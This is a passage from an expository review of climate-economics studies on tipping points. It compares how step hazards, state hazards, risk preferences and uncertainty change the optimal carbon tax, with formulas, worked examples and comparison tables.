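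To find the carbon tax, Lemoine and Traeger ask what one more unit of emissions, e, does to next year's expected value. The cost has three parts:

−∂V₀/∂e + h·(∂V₀/∂e − ∂V₁/∂e) + (∂h/∂e)·(V₀ − V₁)

The first part is the harm the emissions do if the threshold is not crossed. The second is the differential welfare impact. Extra CO2 may do more harm in the changed climate than in the old one, and this part is the difference, weighted by the chance of ending up in the changed climate. The third part, the marginal hazard effect, is the harm from making the crossing more likely.

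Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra unit of emissions causes harm of 10 before the threshold is crossed and 15 after. The hazard, or chance of crossing this year, is 2 percent. The extra unit raises it to 2.1 percent, and crossing causes a loss of 1,000. The differential welfare impact is then 0.02 × 5, or 0.1, and the marginal hazard effect is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. Together they raise the tax from 10 to 11.1, mostly because the extra unit makes crossing more likely.

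The differential welfare impact can also be negative, which weakens the planner's restraint. Lemoine and Traeger give an example from the European debt crisis. More borrowing makes a heavily indebted country more likely to lose investors' confidence. But in 2011 eurozone leaders negotiated a write-down of Greek debt, and other governments that expected similar treatment would count on repaying only part of what they borrowed. Expecting help after a crisis makes each extra euro of debt cheaper beforehand. The marginal hazard effect still discourages borrowing, but less strongly, because the help also makes the crisis less damaging.

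### What the threshold adds to the carbon tax

Without a threshold, the optimal tax in 2015 is about $10 per ton of CO2. In their strongest versions, the feedback tipping point raises it to $13.50 and the carbon sink tipping point raises it to $14. The effect on warming comes much later, because the temperature without a threshold does not peak until 2187. The last column of the table shows the hazard formula applied to each peak.

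| What the planner expects from a crossing | Peak CO2 | Peak warming | Chance of crossing, seen from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ignores the threshold | 637 ppm | 3.3°C | 73% |
| Sensitivity rises to 4°C | 592 ppm | 3.0°C | 64% |
| Sensitivity rises to 6°C | 560 ppm | 2.8°C | 58% |
| Carbon removal falls by 25% | 617 ppm | 3.2°C | 70% |
| Carbon removal falls by 75% | 588 ppm | 3.0°C | 64% |

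Peak warming falls by up to 0.5°C, but the best policy against the strongest feedback still leaves a more than even chance of triggering it. McInerney and Keller found something similar for the Atlantic circulation, where the policy that was best on average prevented few collapses.

I think the damage function explains much of this restraint in the policy response.

In the model, 3°C of warming costs about 2.5 percent of world output and 6°C costs about 9 percent. A crossing that eventually doubles the warming from a given amount of CO2 is expensive, but far less severe than Cropper's catastrophe, which leaves people with nothing to consume. The planner can also cut emissions sharply after a crossing.

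Lemoine and Traeger describe the effect on near-term abatement as modest. This is because each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, so abatement rises less than proportionally with the tax. With the cost figures in their appendix, a tax of $10 in 2015 corresponds to cutting emissions by roughly 15 percent, and a tax of $14 to roughly 18 percent. Raising the tax by 40 percent therefore adds about three percentage points to the cut.

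The increase in the tax grows later, at a speed that depends on what the threshold does. The feedback tipping point has its largest proportional effect on the tax shortly after 2100. If the planner crosses it while atmospheric CO2 is low, sharp emissions cuts can limit the extra warming, but when CO2 is high, they come too late. The carbon sink tipping point has its largest proportional effect shortly after 2050. Crossing it is harmful even early on, because carbon can flow from the land and oceans back into the air whatever the planner does about emissions.

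Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, attributes only a small part of the increase to the effect of emissions on the hazard, whereas Lemoine and Traeger say that this effect is the main one. The disagreement seems to come from what each counts as part of that effect. The marginal hazard effect in the formula covers only a crossing in the coming year, and it is the second-largest component of the increase. The largest is the effect of today's emissions on crossings in all later years, which the formula includes in V₀. Since CO2 emitted now keeps warming the planet for decades, most of the risk it adds falls in those later years.

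### The working paper and the published article

The figures above come from the 2012 working paper, which gives the increase in the near-term tax as up to 45 percent in its abstract and around 40 percent in its conclusion. Lemoine and Traeger published the research in a journal as *Watch Your Step* (2014). The article still includes the unknown threshold and the learning, and still reports a reduction of up to 0.5°C in peak warming. Its abstract stresses that the tax rises more strongly over time. Wiskich gives the article's near-term tax increase as 25 to 40 percent.

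The working paper also covered how a planner who dislikes not knowing the probabilities should act. The article's abstract does not mention this analysis, which Lemoine and Traeger published separately as *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016).

They next combined the two earlier tipping points in one model with a third that makes economic damage rise faster with temperature, in a January 2014 draft called *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*. Each unknown threshold could lie anywhere up to 7.8°C. With that limit, the first crossing was again expected at 2.5°C.

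| Possible tipping points | Optimal tax in 2015, per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|
| None | $5.7 |
| Carbon sinks only | $6.8 |
| Climate feedback only | $7.2 |
| Economic damage only | $8.1 |
| All three | $11 |

With all three, the tax roughly doubles and peak warming falls from almost 4°C to just below 3°C. The final version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, reports nearly the same result.

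The percentages in the two projects are not directly comparable. Nordhaus had raised the damages in DICE to account for catastrophes the model left out, and Lemoine and Traeger removed that allowance from the three-threshold model to avoid counting them twice. The allowance made up about half of the damage at 1°C of warming. The $10 baseline in the working paper still includes it and so already reflects part of the precaution. The 40 percent therefore probably understates what the thresholds would add to a model without such an allowance.

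The draft also estimates that delaying the optimal climate policy until 2050, and following a moderate one until then, would cost $1.9 trillion, even if governments respond in the best way to any threshold crossed before the switch. The optimal tax at the time of the switch is almost the same as it would have been without the delay, so a small change in the tax is poor evidence that delay costs little.

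### Why warming does not stop at the safe boundary

Tsur and Zemel's planner stays put inside the interval. Lemoine and Traeger's planner does the same in a version of their model where temperature responds to CO2 immediately. It lets the temperature rise to some point, then holds it there, at the highest level that has proved safe, for most of the next century.

The reason is that the cost of emissions jumps at the amount that would hold the temperature at this year's level. Each ton above that amount pushes the world into unexplored temperatures and adds to the risk of crossing the threshold. Cutting emissions below it doesn't reduce that risk, because the world has already reached this temperature without a crossing. As abatement gets cheaper over the years, the planner keeps holding the temperature steady until the reduction in ordinary warming damage is enough to justify further cuts.

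In the full model, the oceans delay the warming, so the temperature peaks after CO2 begins to fall. On the path without a threshold, CO2 peaks in 2163 and the temperature 24 years later. The planner usually lets the temperature decline after its peak, because holding it there would require raising emissions again and then adjusting them from year to year, which is not worth doing.

The delay also weakens the incentive to stop exactly at the boundary. A ton of CO2 emitted this year has very little effect on next year's temperature, and therefore on next year's hazard, so the jump in the cost of emissions remains but is small. Once the temperature stops rising, the threshold no longer poses a risk and abatement drops suddenly, yet the temperature keeps falling despite the higher emissions.

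Wiskich reached a different result with a similar threshold. His model also delays warming, which peaks 20 years after a pulse of CO2, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 6°C. The best policy nevertheless holds the temperature at its peak for a long time. Emissions rebound before and during this period, and the carbon tax falls as a share of output.

The severity of the catastrophe probably explains much of the difference. Crossing the threshold multiplies climate damage more than thirtyfold in Wiskich's model, compared with at most fourfold for a given amount of CO2 in Lemoine and Traeger's feedback cases. The larger damage in Wiskich's model can justify staying at the boundary even when the climate responds slowly, which makes it harder to hold the temperature steady.

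Wiskich also points out that even an infinitely costly catastrophe would not require an infinite carbon tax in this kind of model. If past emissions have not already committed the world to further warming, a finite tax can stop the temperature from rising, which reduces the chance of crossing the threshold to zero. This conclusion fails if a catastrophe can still occur while the temperature is constant.

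## Hazards that last as long as warming does

A planner who faces a fixed but unknown threshold can end the danger by preventing further warming. Under a state hazard, the climate can tip in any year, with a probability that depends on how warm it is, so the risk lasts as long as temperatures stay high, even if they stop rising.

The simplest version makes the hazard rate proportional to warming. If T is the warming in degrees Celsius and λ is a constant, the chance of tipping in a given year is

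h = λ·T

With λ = 0.0025, the chance of tipping is 0.25 percent a year at 1°C and 0.5 percent a year at 2°C. If warming stops at 2°C, the chance of getting through the next 50 years without tipping is 0.995^50, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent risk. With a fixed threshold, those 50 years would add no risk, because 2°C would already have proved safe.

| Path over the next 100 years | Added risk, state hazard | Added risk, fixed threshold |
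|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2°C | 39% | 0 |
| Stay at 2°C for 50 years, then 1°C | 31% | 0 |
| Fall to 1°C at once | 22% | 0 |

A state hazard depends on the current temperature, so cooling reduces it. If the threshold is fixed instead, a planner gains no safety by lowering the temperature. Under a state hazard, tipping also becomes almost certain in the very long run unless temperatures come back down. At a steady 2°C, tipping takes 200 years on average, so cutting emissions mostly delays it.

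### Why the climate might behave like this

Lontzek, Cai and Judd (2012), in *Tipping Points in a Dynamic Stochastic IAM*, reject a fixed threshold because it implies that any temperature the world has reached safely will stay safe. In their model, the climate can tip even while it is cooling. They argue that the global average temperature is a single statistic for a very complex system, so a planner can't use it to predict exactly when the system will tip. They don't claim that the physics itself is random. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, add that natural variability could trigger tipping earlier or later even if scientists knew the threshold precisely.

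In these models, a long period without tipping doesn't lower the planner's estimate of the risk, though it should if the randomness partly stands for ignorance. After a century at 2°C without tipping, the planner still expects a 0.5 percent chance of tipping the next year, while a planner unsure of λ would lower the estimate. The extra abatement therefore can't be a way to gain time to learn about the danger.

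Modeling a tipping point as a random jump in temperature also leaves out what happens near an actual one, as Titton (2024) argues in *The Dangers of Abatement Procrastination in a Tipping Climate*. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight and cause more melting. If this feedback is strong enough, the climate has two stable temperatures at the same CO2 concentration, and removing the CO2 that caused the jump doesn't bring back the cooler one. Titton compared the best emissions path in such a climate with the best path when temperature jumps at random. Emissions fell more slowly on the path with random jumps, at roughly the pace that suits a climate with fast warming and no tipping point. However, Titton assumes that the planner choosing the path knows how the ice feedback works, so the result reflects the effect of the feedback more than uncertainty about where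 the tipping point lies.

### Turning expert opinion into a hazard rate

Lontzek, Cai and colleagues added a state hazard to DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy), a version of Nordhaus's DICE with yearly steps and random events. They took the hazard from a survey in which climate scientists estimated the probability of each of five events by 2200, under three ranges of future temperature. The events were reorganisation of the Atlantic circulation, irreversible loss of Greenland's ice, collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and stronger El Niño swings.

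To get from these probabilities to a yearly hazard, they worked backwards. Suppose an expert sees a 63 percent chance of tipping if warming rises steadily from 0 to 4°C over 200 years. The average warming is 2°C, so the total exposure is 400 degree-years, and λ has to satisfy

1 − e^(−400λ) = 0.63

which gives λ = 0.0025.

The same answer would fit a fixed threshold if the expert meant a 63 percent chance that the threshold lies below 4°C. The two interpretations differ only once warming stops. At a steady 4°C, the state hazard adds a risk of 1 percent a year and the fixed threshold adds none. The survey is therefore better evidence for the size of the risk during warming than for the assumption that the risk continues afterwards.

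The average expert's answers gave a λ of 0.0025. The model measures warming from 2000, so it treats that year's climate as safe. Other surveys suggest much higher rates. The 2012 paper used a survey about the Atlantic circulation alone. The average optimistic expert's answers implied a hazard of about 1 percent a year at 2°C above the preindustrial level, and the average pessimistic expert's answers implied about 4 percent.

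In the climate-economy model DSICE, the chance that the climate has tipped is about 2.5 percent by 2050, 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200. The damage from tipping rises evenly over 50 years to 10 percent of world output and is permanent. Lontzek and colleagues consider 50 years suitable for the Amazon, for example, and they also tried periods from 5 to 500 years.

### A higher tax from the first year

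Some of these studies give prices per ton of carbon and others per ton of CO2. A ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of CO2, so a tax of $36.70 per ton of carbon equals a tax of $10 per ton of CO2.

In the DSICE model, accounting for the risk of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax for 2005 by roughly 50 percent, to $55.6 per ton of carbon, or about $15 per ton of CO2. The stricter policy delays the expected date of tipping by 20 years, from 2214 to 2234.

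Lontzek and colleagues also ran the model with final losses from 2.5 to 20 percent of output and with a hazard of 0.45 percent per degree per year. Doubling the loss roughly doubles the amount added to the tax. A rapid, high-impact event raises the tax by more than 200 percent, and in the most extreme cases the policy delays tipping by more than a century. The added amount is smaller when the damage unfolds more slowly, so they concluded that the tax was too high in earlier models that assumed instant losses.

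The tax without tipping grows by an average of 1.68 percent a year, reaching $173 per ton of carbon in 2100. The part that tipping adds grows by only 0.81 percent a year, so it falls from about half of the baseline tax in 2005 to about a quarter in 2100. The planner's extra precaution is therefore proportionally larger in the early years.

### Insurance, or a constant risk per degree

Lontzek and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the added tax to an insurance premium. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because it protects them when they are worst off. Similarly, abatement makes output less variable as well as raising its expected level, so the planner accepts a lower return on abatement than on ordinary investment. In effect, the planner discounts the damage from tipping at a low rate, which produces a tax that starts high and grows slowly. They conclude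 that a strict climate policy can follow from market discount rates, without giving future generations special moral weight.

Most of the slow growth probably has a simpler cause, which is that the hazard in DSICE rises linearly with warming. Each further degree adds the same 0.25 percent a year, whereas ordinary damage in DICE rises with the square of warming, so each further degree does more harm than the last.

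For a rough estimate, suppose the planner discounts future output at 2 percent a year after allowing for growth. A loss that builds up to 10 percent of output over 50 years and then lasts forever has a present value of about 3.2 years of output. Multiplying this by the 0.25 percent chance that one more degree for one year triggers the loss gives an expected cost of 0.8 percent of a year's output. For ordinary damage, the table uses the earlier figure of 2.5 percent of output at 3°C.

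| Warming | Ordinary damage from one more degree for a year | Tipping risk from one more degree for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.6% of output | 0.8% of output |
| 2°C | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 3°C | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The cost of ordinary damage triples while the cost of the tipping risk stays the same, and the calculation includes no risk aversion. A test by Lontzek and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced the random event with a steeper damage function, in which damage rises with the fourth or sixth power of warming, the carbon tax grew faster instead of slower.

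Averaging also explains part of the slow growth. The reported tax is the mean of 10,000 simulated futures, including those in which the climate has already tipped and there is nothing left to prevent. If the addition disappears in those futures, its average grows about 0.15 percentage points a year more slowly up to 2100.

*On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World* gives another possible reason for slower growth in the optimal carbon price, which is that uncertainty resolves gradually. The price still rises in that study.

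Lemoine and Traeger's premium grows because, in their model, each further degree of warming is more likely to trigger tipping than the last, as long as the climate has not yet tipped, and because a switch to a more sensitive climate does more harm when CO2 is already high. In their draft with three thresholds, the premium rises from $5.3 per ton of CO2 in 2015 to $14.4 in 2050 if the climate has not tipped by then. That is about 2.9 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as their baseline tax grows.

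Lontzek and colleagues call it scientifically questionable that climate sensitivity or carbon sinks change instantly in Lemoine and Traeger's model. The objection is reasonable, but making the change gradual would not remove the main difference between the two models, because in Lemoine and Traeger's the hazard per degree would still rise with every step of warming that proved safe.

### Uncertain growth and different preferences

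In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (2017; journal version by Cai and Lontzek, 2019), Cai, Judd and Lontzek added random economic growth to DSICE and changed the planner's preferences. In DICE, one number sets both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes unequal consumption between dates. Epstein–Zin preferences separate the two, so Cai, Judd and Lontzek could assume a planner who strongly dislikes risk but readily gives up consumption today for the sake of richer people later.

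The table shows the social cost of carbon in 2005. Where the table includes tipping, each degree of warming adds 0.35 percentage points to the annual hazard of tipping. Tipping reduces output by 5 percent on average, and the planner learns the final size of the loss only when tipping begins.

| What the model includes | Per ton of carbon | Per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE preferences, no risk | $37 | $10 |
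| New preferences, no risk | $94 | $26 |
| New preferences, uncertain growth | $61 | $17 |
| New preferences, tipping | $188 | $51 |
| New preferences, uncertain growth and tipping | $124 | $34 |

Tipping doubles the social cost of carbon whether or not growth is uncertain. Uncertain growth lowers that cost because a very risk-averse planner gives great weight to futures in which the economy does badly. The planner therefore acts more as if growth will be slow, and slow growth reduces the value of preventing later damage.

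The change in preferences alone raises the figure from $37 to $94, before any risk enters the model, so it is easy to overstate the effect of tipping. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported a fivefold increase, from about $38 without tipping to $189 with it. The 2017 version compares nearly the same result with $94 and reports a doubling. The 2017 comparison is the right one for measuring the effect of tipping because it changes nothing else.

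### Several tipping points at once

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) reports the largest increase in this group of studies. It models five separate tipping points in DSICE, each with its own hazard, damage and speed, and uses the expert survey to estimate how each event changes the odds of the others. Each event alone reduces output by 5 to 15 percent, and all five together reduce it by 38 percent. Because the events are unlikely early on and slow to unfold, the expected loss is only 0.53 percent of output in 2100.

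The social cost of carbon in 2010 nevertheless rises from $15 to $116 per ton of CO2. The planner stops CO2 emissions by 2050 and keeps warming below 1.5°C. The chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 falls from 46 percent under the baseline policy to 11 percent.

Preferences again explain much of the increase. Without any tipping points, switching from DICE to Epstein–Zin preferences raises the cost from $15 to $36, and adding the tipping points multiplies that by 3.2. With DICE preferences, the same tipping points raise the cost from $15 to only $28, a factor of 1.9, which is about the same as for Lemoine and Traeger's three thresholds. Most of the gap between the doubling recommended in one study and the eightfold increase recommended in the other therefore disappears when both planners have DICE preferences. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because the baselines, damages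 and kinds of hazard still differ.

Interactions between the tipping points raise the cost only modestly, from $109 to $116 in the five-point model. In Lemoine and Traeger's draft, three thresholds together add 5 percent more to the 2015 tax than the sum of their separate effects, and 30 percent more to the 2050 tax.

Interactions between tipping events matter much more after one has occurred. The social cost of carbon normally falls after a tipping event, because emissions cuts can no longer prevent it. But if the Greenland ice sheet tips first, the cost jumps, because the meltwater raises the chance that the Atlantic circulation will collapse, the most damaging of the five events. A planner who has failed to prevent one event may therefore have a stronger reason to cut emissions than before.

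Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) combined published models of eight tipping points and found a much smaller effect, an increase of about 25 percent in the social cost of carbon. They also estimated a one-in-ten chance that tipping points more than double it. The Energy Mix, a climate news site, reported that the study left out the dieback of boreal forests, changes in the West African monsoon and some of the interactions. Keen, Lenton and colleagues replied in 2022 that damage estimates this low were incompatible with the science of tipping points. Lenton also worked on the 2015 and 2016 DSICE studies, so part of this dispute is about how much output a tipping event would destroy.

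### The increases side by side

The next table gives the main estimates in dollars per ton of CO2. Each comes from comparing a model with tipping to the same model without tipping, with preferences unchanged.

| Study and case | Kind of hazard | Without tipping | With tipping | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, strongest single threshold | Step | $10 | $14 | 40% |
| Lemoine and Traeger, three thresholds | Step | $5.7 | $11 | 93% |
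| Lontzek and colleagues (2015), main case | State | $10 | $15 | 51% |
| Lontzek and colleagues (2015), rapid and high-impact | State | $10 | Over $30 | Over 200% |
| Cai and colleagues (2017), with uncertain growth | State | $17 | $34 | 103% |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), DICE preferences | State | $15 | $28 | 87% |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), Epstein–Zin preferences | State | $36 | $116 | 222% |

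State hazards don't consistently raise the first year's tax more than step hazards do. That tax seems to depend more on the size of the loss, how fast it unfolds and the planner's preferences. The kind of hazard has a clearer effect on what happens later, including whether stopping further warming is enough.

Percentages also depend on the baseline, and current baselines are higher. The 2026 version of Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon* covers 528 papers, whose estimates average $411 per ton of carbon, or about $112 per ton of CO2. The studies added in that version average $629 per ton of carbon. Tol's figures don't isolate the effect of tipping points. The $5 per ton of CO2 that tipping adds in the main DSICE case would be a small fraction of these averages, but a planner who discounts the future less, for example, would also put a higher price on tipping.

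A baseline can lag behind research. In 2021, for example, the United States government was using a figure of $51 per ton of CO2. Gernot Wagner, who worked with Dietz on the 2021 study, said in an interview for Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* that the figure was based on decade-old assumptions.

### How much of the increase is a price on risk

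Adding a tipping point to a model raises the planner's average expected loss and makes the planner less sure how large the loss will be. Only the added uncertainty gives a risk-averse planner a reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk.

An example with invented numbers separates the two. A planner has 100 to consume and faces a 10 percent chance of losing part of it. Economists measure risk aversion with a number that is zero for someone who cares only about the average outcome. DICE uses 2, and the 2017 DSICE paper uses 10. The last two columns show the most the planner would give up to eliminate the risk.

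| Possible loss | Average loss | Worth paying at risk aversion 2 | Worth paying at risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.1 | 35.5 |

When the possible loss is 10, a planner with DICE's risk aversion pays only about a tenth more than the average loss. When the possible loss is 50, the same planner pays almost twice the average loss, and the very risk-averse planner pays seven times as much. The small premium at a loss of 10 is another reason to doubt that insurance explains most of the 2015 DSICE result, because that result combines a 10 percent loss with DICE preferences.

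The larger models allow a similar comparison, because Cai and colleagues (2015, 2016) varied risk aversion while leaving the tipping points unchanged. The figures are again in dollars per ton of CO2. Risk aversion in the low, middle and high columns is 0.5, 10 and 20 for the single tipping points, and 0.67, about 3 and 10 for the five together.

| Tipping points | No tipping | Low risk aversion | Main case | High risk aversion |
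|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, average loss 5% over 50 years | $26 | $47 | $52 | $59 |
| Five interacting | $36 | $104 | $116 | $146 |
| One, average loss 10% over 5 years | $26 | $101 | $160 | $223 |

If the planner is nearly indifferent to risk, a single moderate tipping point still raises the tax by about 80 percent as much as in the main case. With five interacting tipping points, the figure is 85 percent. Most of the increase therefore comes from adding a loss that the baseline left out. A planner who knew of no tipping points but included the same average loss in the ordinary damage function would probably choose a similar tax.

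In the severe case, by contrast, which combines a higher hazard with a fast loss of very uncertain size, only 56 percent of the increase remains at low risk aversion. At high risk aversion, the price of risk accounts for more than half of the increase. Uncertainty about how bad tipping would be also matters more when the average loss is large. In Cai and colleagues' 2017 results, making the size of a fast 2.5 percent loss uncertain raises the social cost of carbon from $132 to $135 per ton of carbon, while doing the same for a 10 percent loss raises it from $349 to $413.

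The 2017 paper offers one piece of evidence for a larger insurance motive. Its model implicitly discounts climate damage at 3.7 percent without tipping and 2.4 percent with it, and Cai, Judd and Lontzek attribute the difference partly to a demand for insurance. But in the nearly identical 2015 version, reducing risk aversion from 10 to 0.5 lowers the social cost of carbon only from $189 to $171 per ton of carbon, so most of the difference in discount rates probably has another cause.

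Both DICE and Epstein–Zin preferences may also miss a kind of risk that tipping points create. Suppose two generations can each be well off or badly off. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both are well off or both are badly off. In the other, it decides which one is well off and which is badly off. A planner who adds up the generations' expected well-being is indifferent between the gambles, but many people would prefer the second because it rules out both being badly off. Early tipping resembles the first gamble because every later generation bears the loss.

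Fillon, Guivarch and Taconet (2023), in *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion*, gave their planner this preference, which raised the social cost of carbon by 30 percent for a tipping point that permanently increases damage by 10 percent. In the two moderate cases in the table above, going from low risk aversion to the main case adds only about 11 percent.

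## When uncertainty lowers early abatement

Including a tipping point in a climate model usually raises the optimal carbon tax, but greater uncertainty about the tipping point can lower the tax. Keller, Bolker and Bradford found such an effect for the Atlantic circulation. Other economists have since found cases in which a planner who knows less now, or expects to know more later, should cut emissions less today.

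### How wide the range of possible thresholds is

A lake can take in phosphorus for years and then turn suddenly from clear to choked with algae. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, modeled such a lake to study how precaution changes with uncertainty. In the model, some pollution carries over from one period to the next, people add more because polluting benefits them, and random events push the total up or down. When pollution rises above a threshold, the lake recycles phosphorus, which adds a fixed amount of pollution in every period. The lake recovers if pollution falls back below the threshold.

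A manager who knew which side of the threshold the lake would be on would aim for a fixed target level of pollution. Precaution is how far below that target the manager keeps expected pollution. The table comes from solving Brozović and Schlenker's equation with an expected threshold of 0.88 and their parameter values, which give a target of 0.68.

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Precautionary cut, as a share of the target |
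|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 15% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 4% |

The manager takes some precaution even when the threshold is known, because a random event could still push the lake across it. As the prior widens, more probability falls on thresholds close to the planned level of pollution, where cutting pollution can prevent a crossing. Widening it further moves probability to thresholds where a cut achieves nothing, either because they are so high that the lake is safe anyway or because they are so low that the lake has already crossed them.

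Earlier lake studies had concluded that more uncertainty about the threshold always favours more precaution. Brozović and Schlenker point out that some results in two of those studies show the same rise and fall. One study didn't report the pattern, and the other dismissed it as an artifact of the numerical method.

The pattern can also explain some policy disputes. In Brozović and Schlenker's example, climate pessimists and optimists expect the threshold in the same place, but the pessimists are less sure of it, with a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.1. According to the table, both groups want about the same cut today. But if research slightly reduces the uncertainty, the pessimists have a reason to cut more and the optimists have a reason to cut less.

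With other priors, regulators can also disagree about today's policy. Suppose pollution is heading for 30, holding it at 25 costs 7, and crossing the threshold costs 100 (these numbers are invented). Four regulators agree on these figures, and each one's prior for the threshold has a mean of 40.

| Threshold equally likely anywhere from | Chance that it lies between 25 and 30 | Expected saving from holding at 25 | Best policy |
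|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 | 0% | 0 | Let pollution rise |
| 25 to 55 | 16.7% | 16.7 | Hold at 25 |
| 20 to 60 | 12.5% | 12.5 | Hold at 25 |
| 0 to 80 | 6.3% | 6.3 | Let pollution rise |

The most confident regulator and the least confident one both let pollution rise, for different reasons. The first is sure that 30 is safe, while the second thinks the threshold could be almost anywhere, so a small cut probably won't matter. *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozovic and Schlenker, 2011) suggests that real regulators may disagree because they differ in how confident they are about the threshold. Some want immediate cuts until scientists know more, and others want no costly cuts until then, although both may have the same goals and the same model of the system.

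In their 2012 working paper, Lemoine and Traeger used a climate model in which they varied the highest temperature at which the threshold could lie from 3°C to 9°C. As this limit rose and the prior widened, the optimal carbon tax fell towards its level without a threshold. The reason lies in their hazard formula, which the table applies to a world that starts at 0.73°C of warming, as their model does in 2005.

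| Highest possible threshold | Expected threshold | Risk in the next 0.1°C | Chance of crossing before 3.33°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1.9°C | 4.4% | 100% |
| 4.27°C | 2.5°C | 2.8% | 73% |
| 6°C | 3.4°C | 1.9% | 49% |
| 9°C | 4.9°C | 1.2% | 31% |

Raising the limit makes the planner less certain, but it also moves the expected threshold further away. The tax therefore falls partly because the danger is more distant, and the test can't separate this from the effect of greater uncertainty.

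Chang (2017), in *Mathematical Programming Tools to Deal with Uncertainty in Climate Economics*, found that even priors with the same mean and standard deviation can lead to different levels of near-term abatement and different values for better information. Chang doubted that anyone could estimate the distribution precisely enough to choose between these priors. Today's decision depends mostly on how much probability lies in the range of warming that today's policy could prevent, and calling thresholds "very uncertain" gives little information about that probability.

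### Dangers that policy can hardly influence

A landowner whose forest may burn down has a reason to cut the timber early. Clarke and Reed (1994) found that a similar motive can apply to pollution that may trigger a collapse. Tsur and Zemel describe this response as aggressive exploitation to get the most benefit before the event occurs.

Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, worked out when this motive outweighs precaution. Their example is a fishery, but they intend the model to cover greenhouse gases too, with a clean atmosphere in place of the fish and emissions in place of the catch. If s is the stock of fish and G(s) its yearly growth, the owner without any risk of collapse keeps the stock at the level where

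G′(s) = r

Here r is the discount rate. One more fish left in the water then adds as much to future growth as the owner could earn by selling it and investing the money. If the stock may collapse to zero with a constant hazard rate λ, the condition becomes

G′(s) = r + λ

The risk of collapse has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate. In an invented example, growth is 0.2·s·(1 − s), where s is the fish stock as a share of the most the water can support, and the discount rate is 4 percent. With no risk of collapse, the owner keeps the stock at 40 percent. A 4 percent yearly chance of collapse lowers this to 30 percent, because fish left in the water may never be sold.

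If a larger stock makes a collapse less likely, a third term appears:

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)·G(s) / (r + λ(s))

The slope λ′(s) is negative, so this term favours keeping more fish. In the example, the two motives cancel if raising the stock from 40 to 50 percent would lower the yearly hazard from 4 percent to about 3.3 percent. If the hazard would fall only to 3.8 percent, the owner should fish more than if there were no danger, and if it would fall to 2 percent, the owner should fish less.

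Polasky and colleagues also considered a milder event, after which the fish survive but grow more slowly. Their results depend on which event could happen and on whether the owner can change its probability.

| What the event does | Owner can't change the odds | Owner can change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | Exploit more | More or less, depending on which motive is stronger |
| Slows later growth | No change | Exploit less |

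When the event only slows the fish stock's growth, the owner can still sell the remaining fish afterwards at the same price, so they have no reason to hurry. If the owner also can't change the odds of the event, the best plan is to fish as usual and adjust once it occurs. This exact result depends on a constant price. A planner for a whole economy, who values extra consumption more when people are poor, might save more before a loss that nobody can prevent.

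Most of the climate models described so far belong in the bottom right of the table. In these models, the economy keeps running after the threshold is crossed, but with higher damage or a more sensitive climate, and emissions affect the odds of crossing it. Polasky and colleagues conclude that the possibility of such shifts should reduce current emissions. The motive to consume early becomes important when a catastrophe would destroy nearly everything, as in Cropper's model. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't always justify more restraint, because it also reduces the value of what the planner saves.

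Brozović and Schlenker found a related limit in their lake model. When random swings in pollution become very large, the manager's choices barely affect whether the lake crosses the threshold, so the manager's precaution falls towards zero.

### Faster learning

In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes let the planner pay for better information. The planner doesn't know the climate sensitivity and updates an estimate of it each year from the measured temperature. The model has no threshold, and the danger comes from the small chance that the climate is extremely sensitive.

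That chance is hard to dismiss because of how feedbacks work. If f measures how strongly effects such as extra water vapour amplify warming, the sensitivity in the model is

1.2 / (1 − f)

Small errors in f lead to very large errors in estimated warming. The planner's best initial estimate of f is 0.65, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. If f is one standard deviation higher, at 0.78, the sensitivity is 5.5°C, and if it is two standard deviations higher, the sensitivity is about 13°C.

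Yearly temperatures reveal f only slowly, because weather and measurement errors obscure its effect. The planner can't control the weather but can reduce measurement errors by paying for more weather stations and buoys. Hwang and colleagues found that this research lowers the optimal carbon tax. The tax is highest when the planner never learns, lower when the planner learns from existing measurements, lower still with paid research, and lowest when the planner knows the sensitivity from the start.

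A planner needs less insurance today against extreme climate sensitivity if they expect evidence to rule it out, or to confirm it while there is still time to respond. If they never learn, they have to insure against it permanently.

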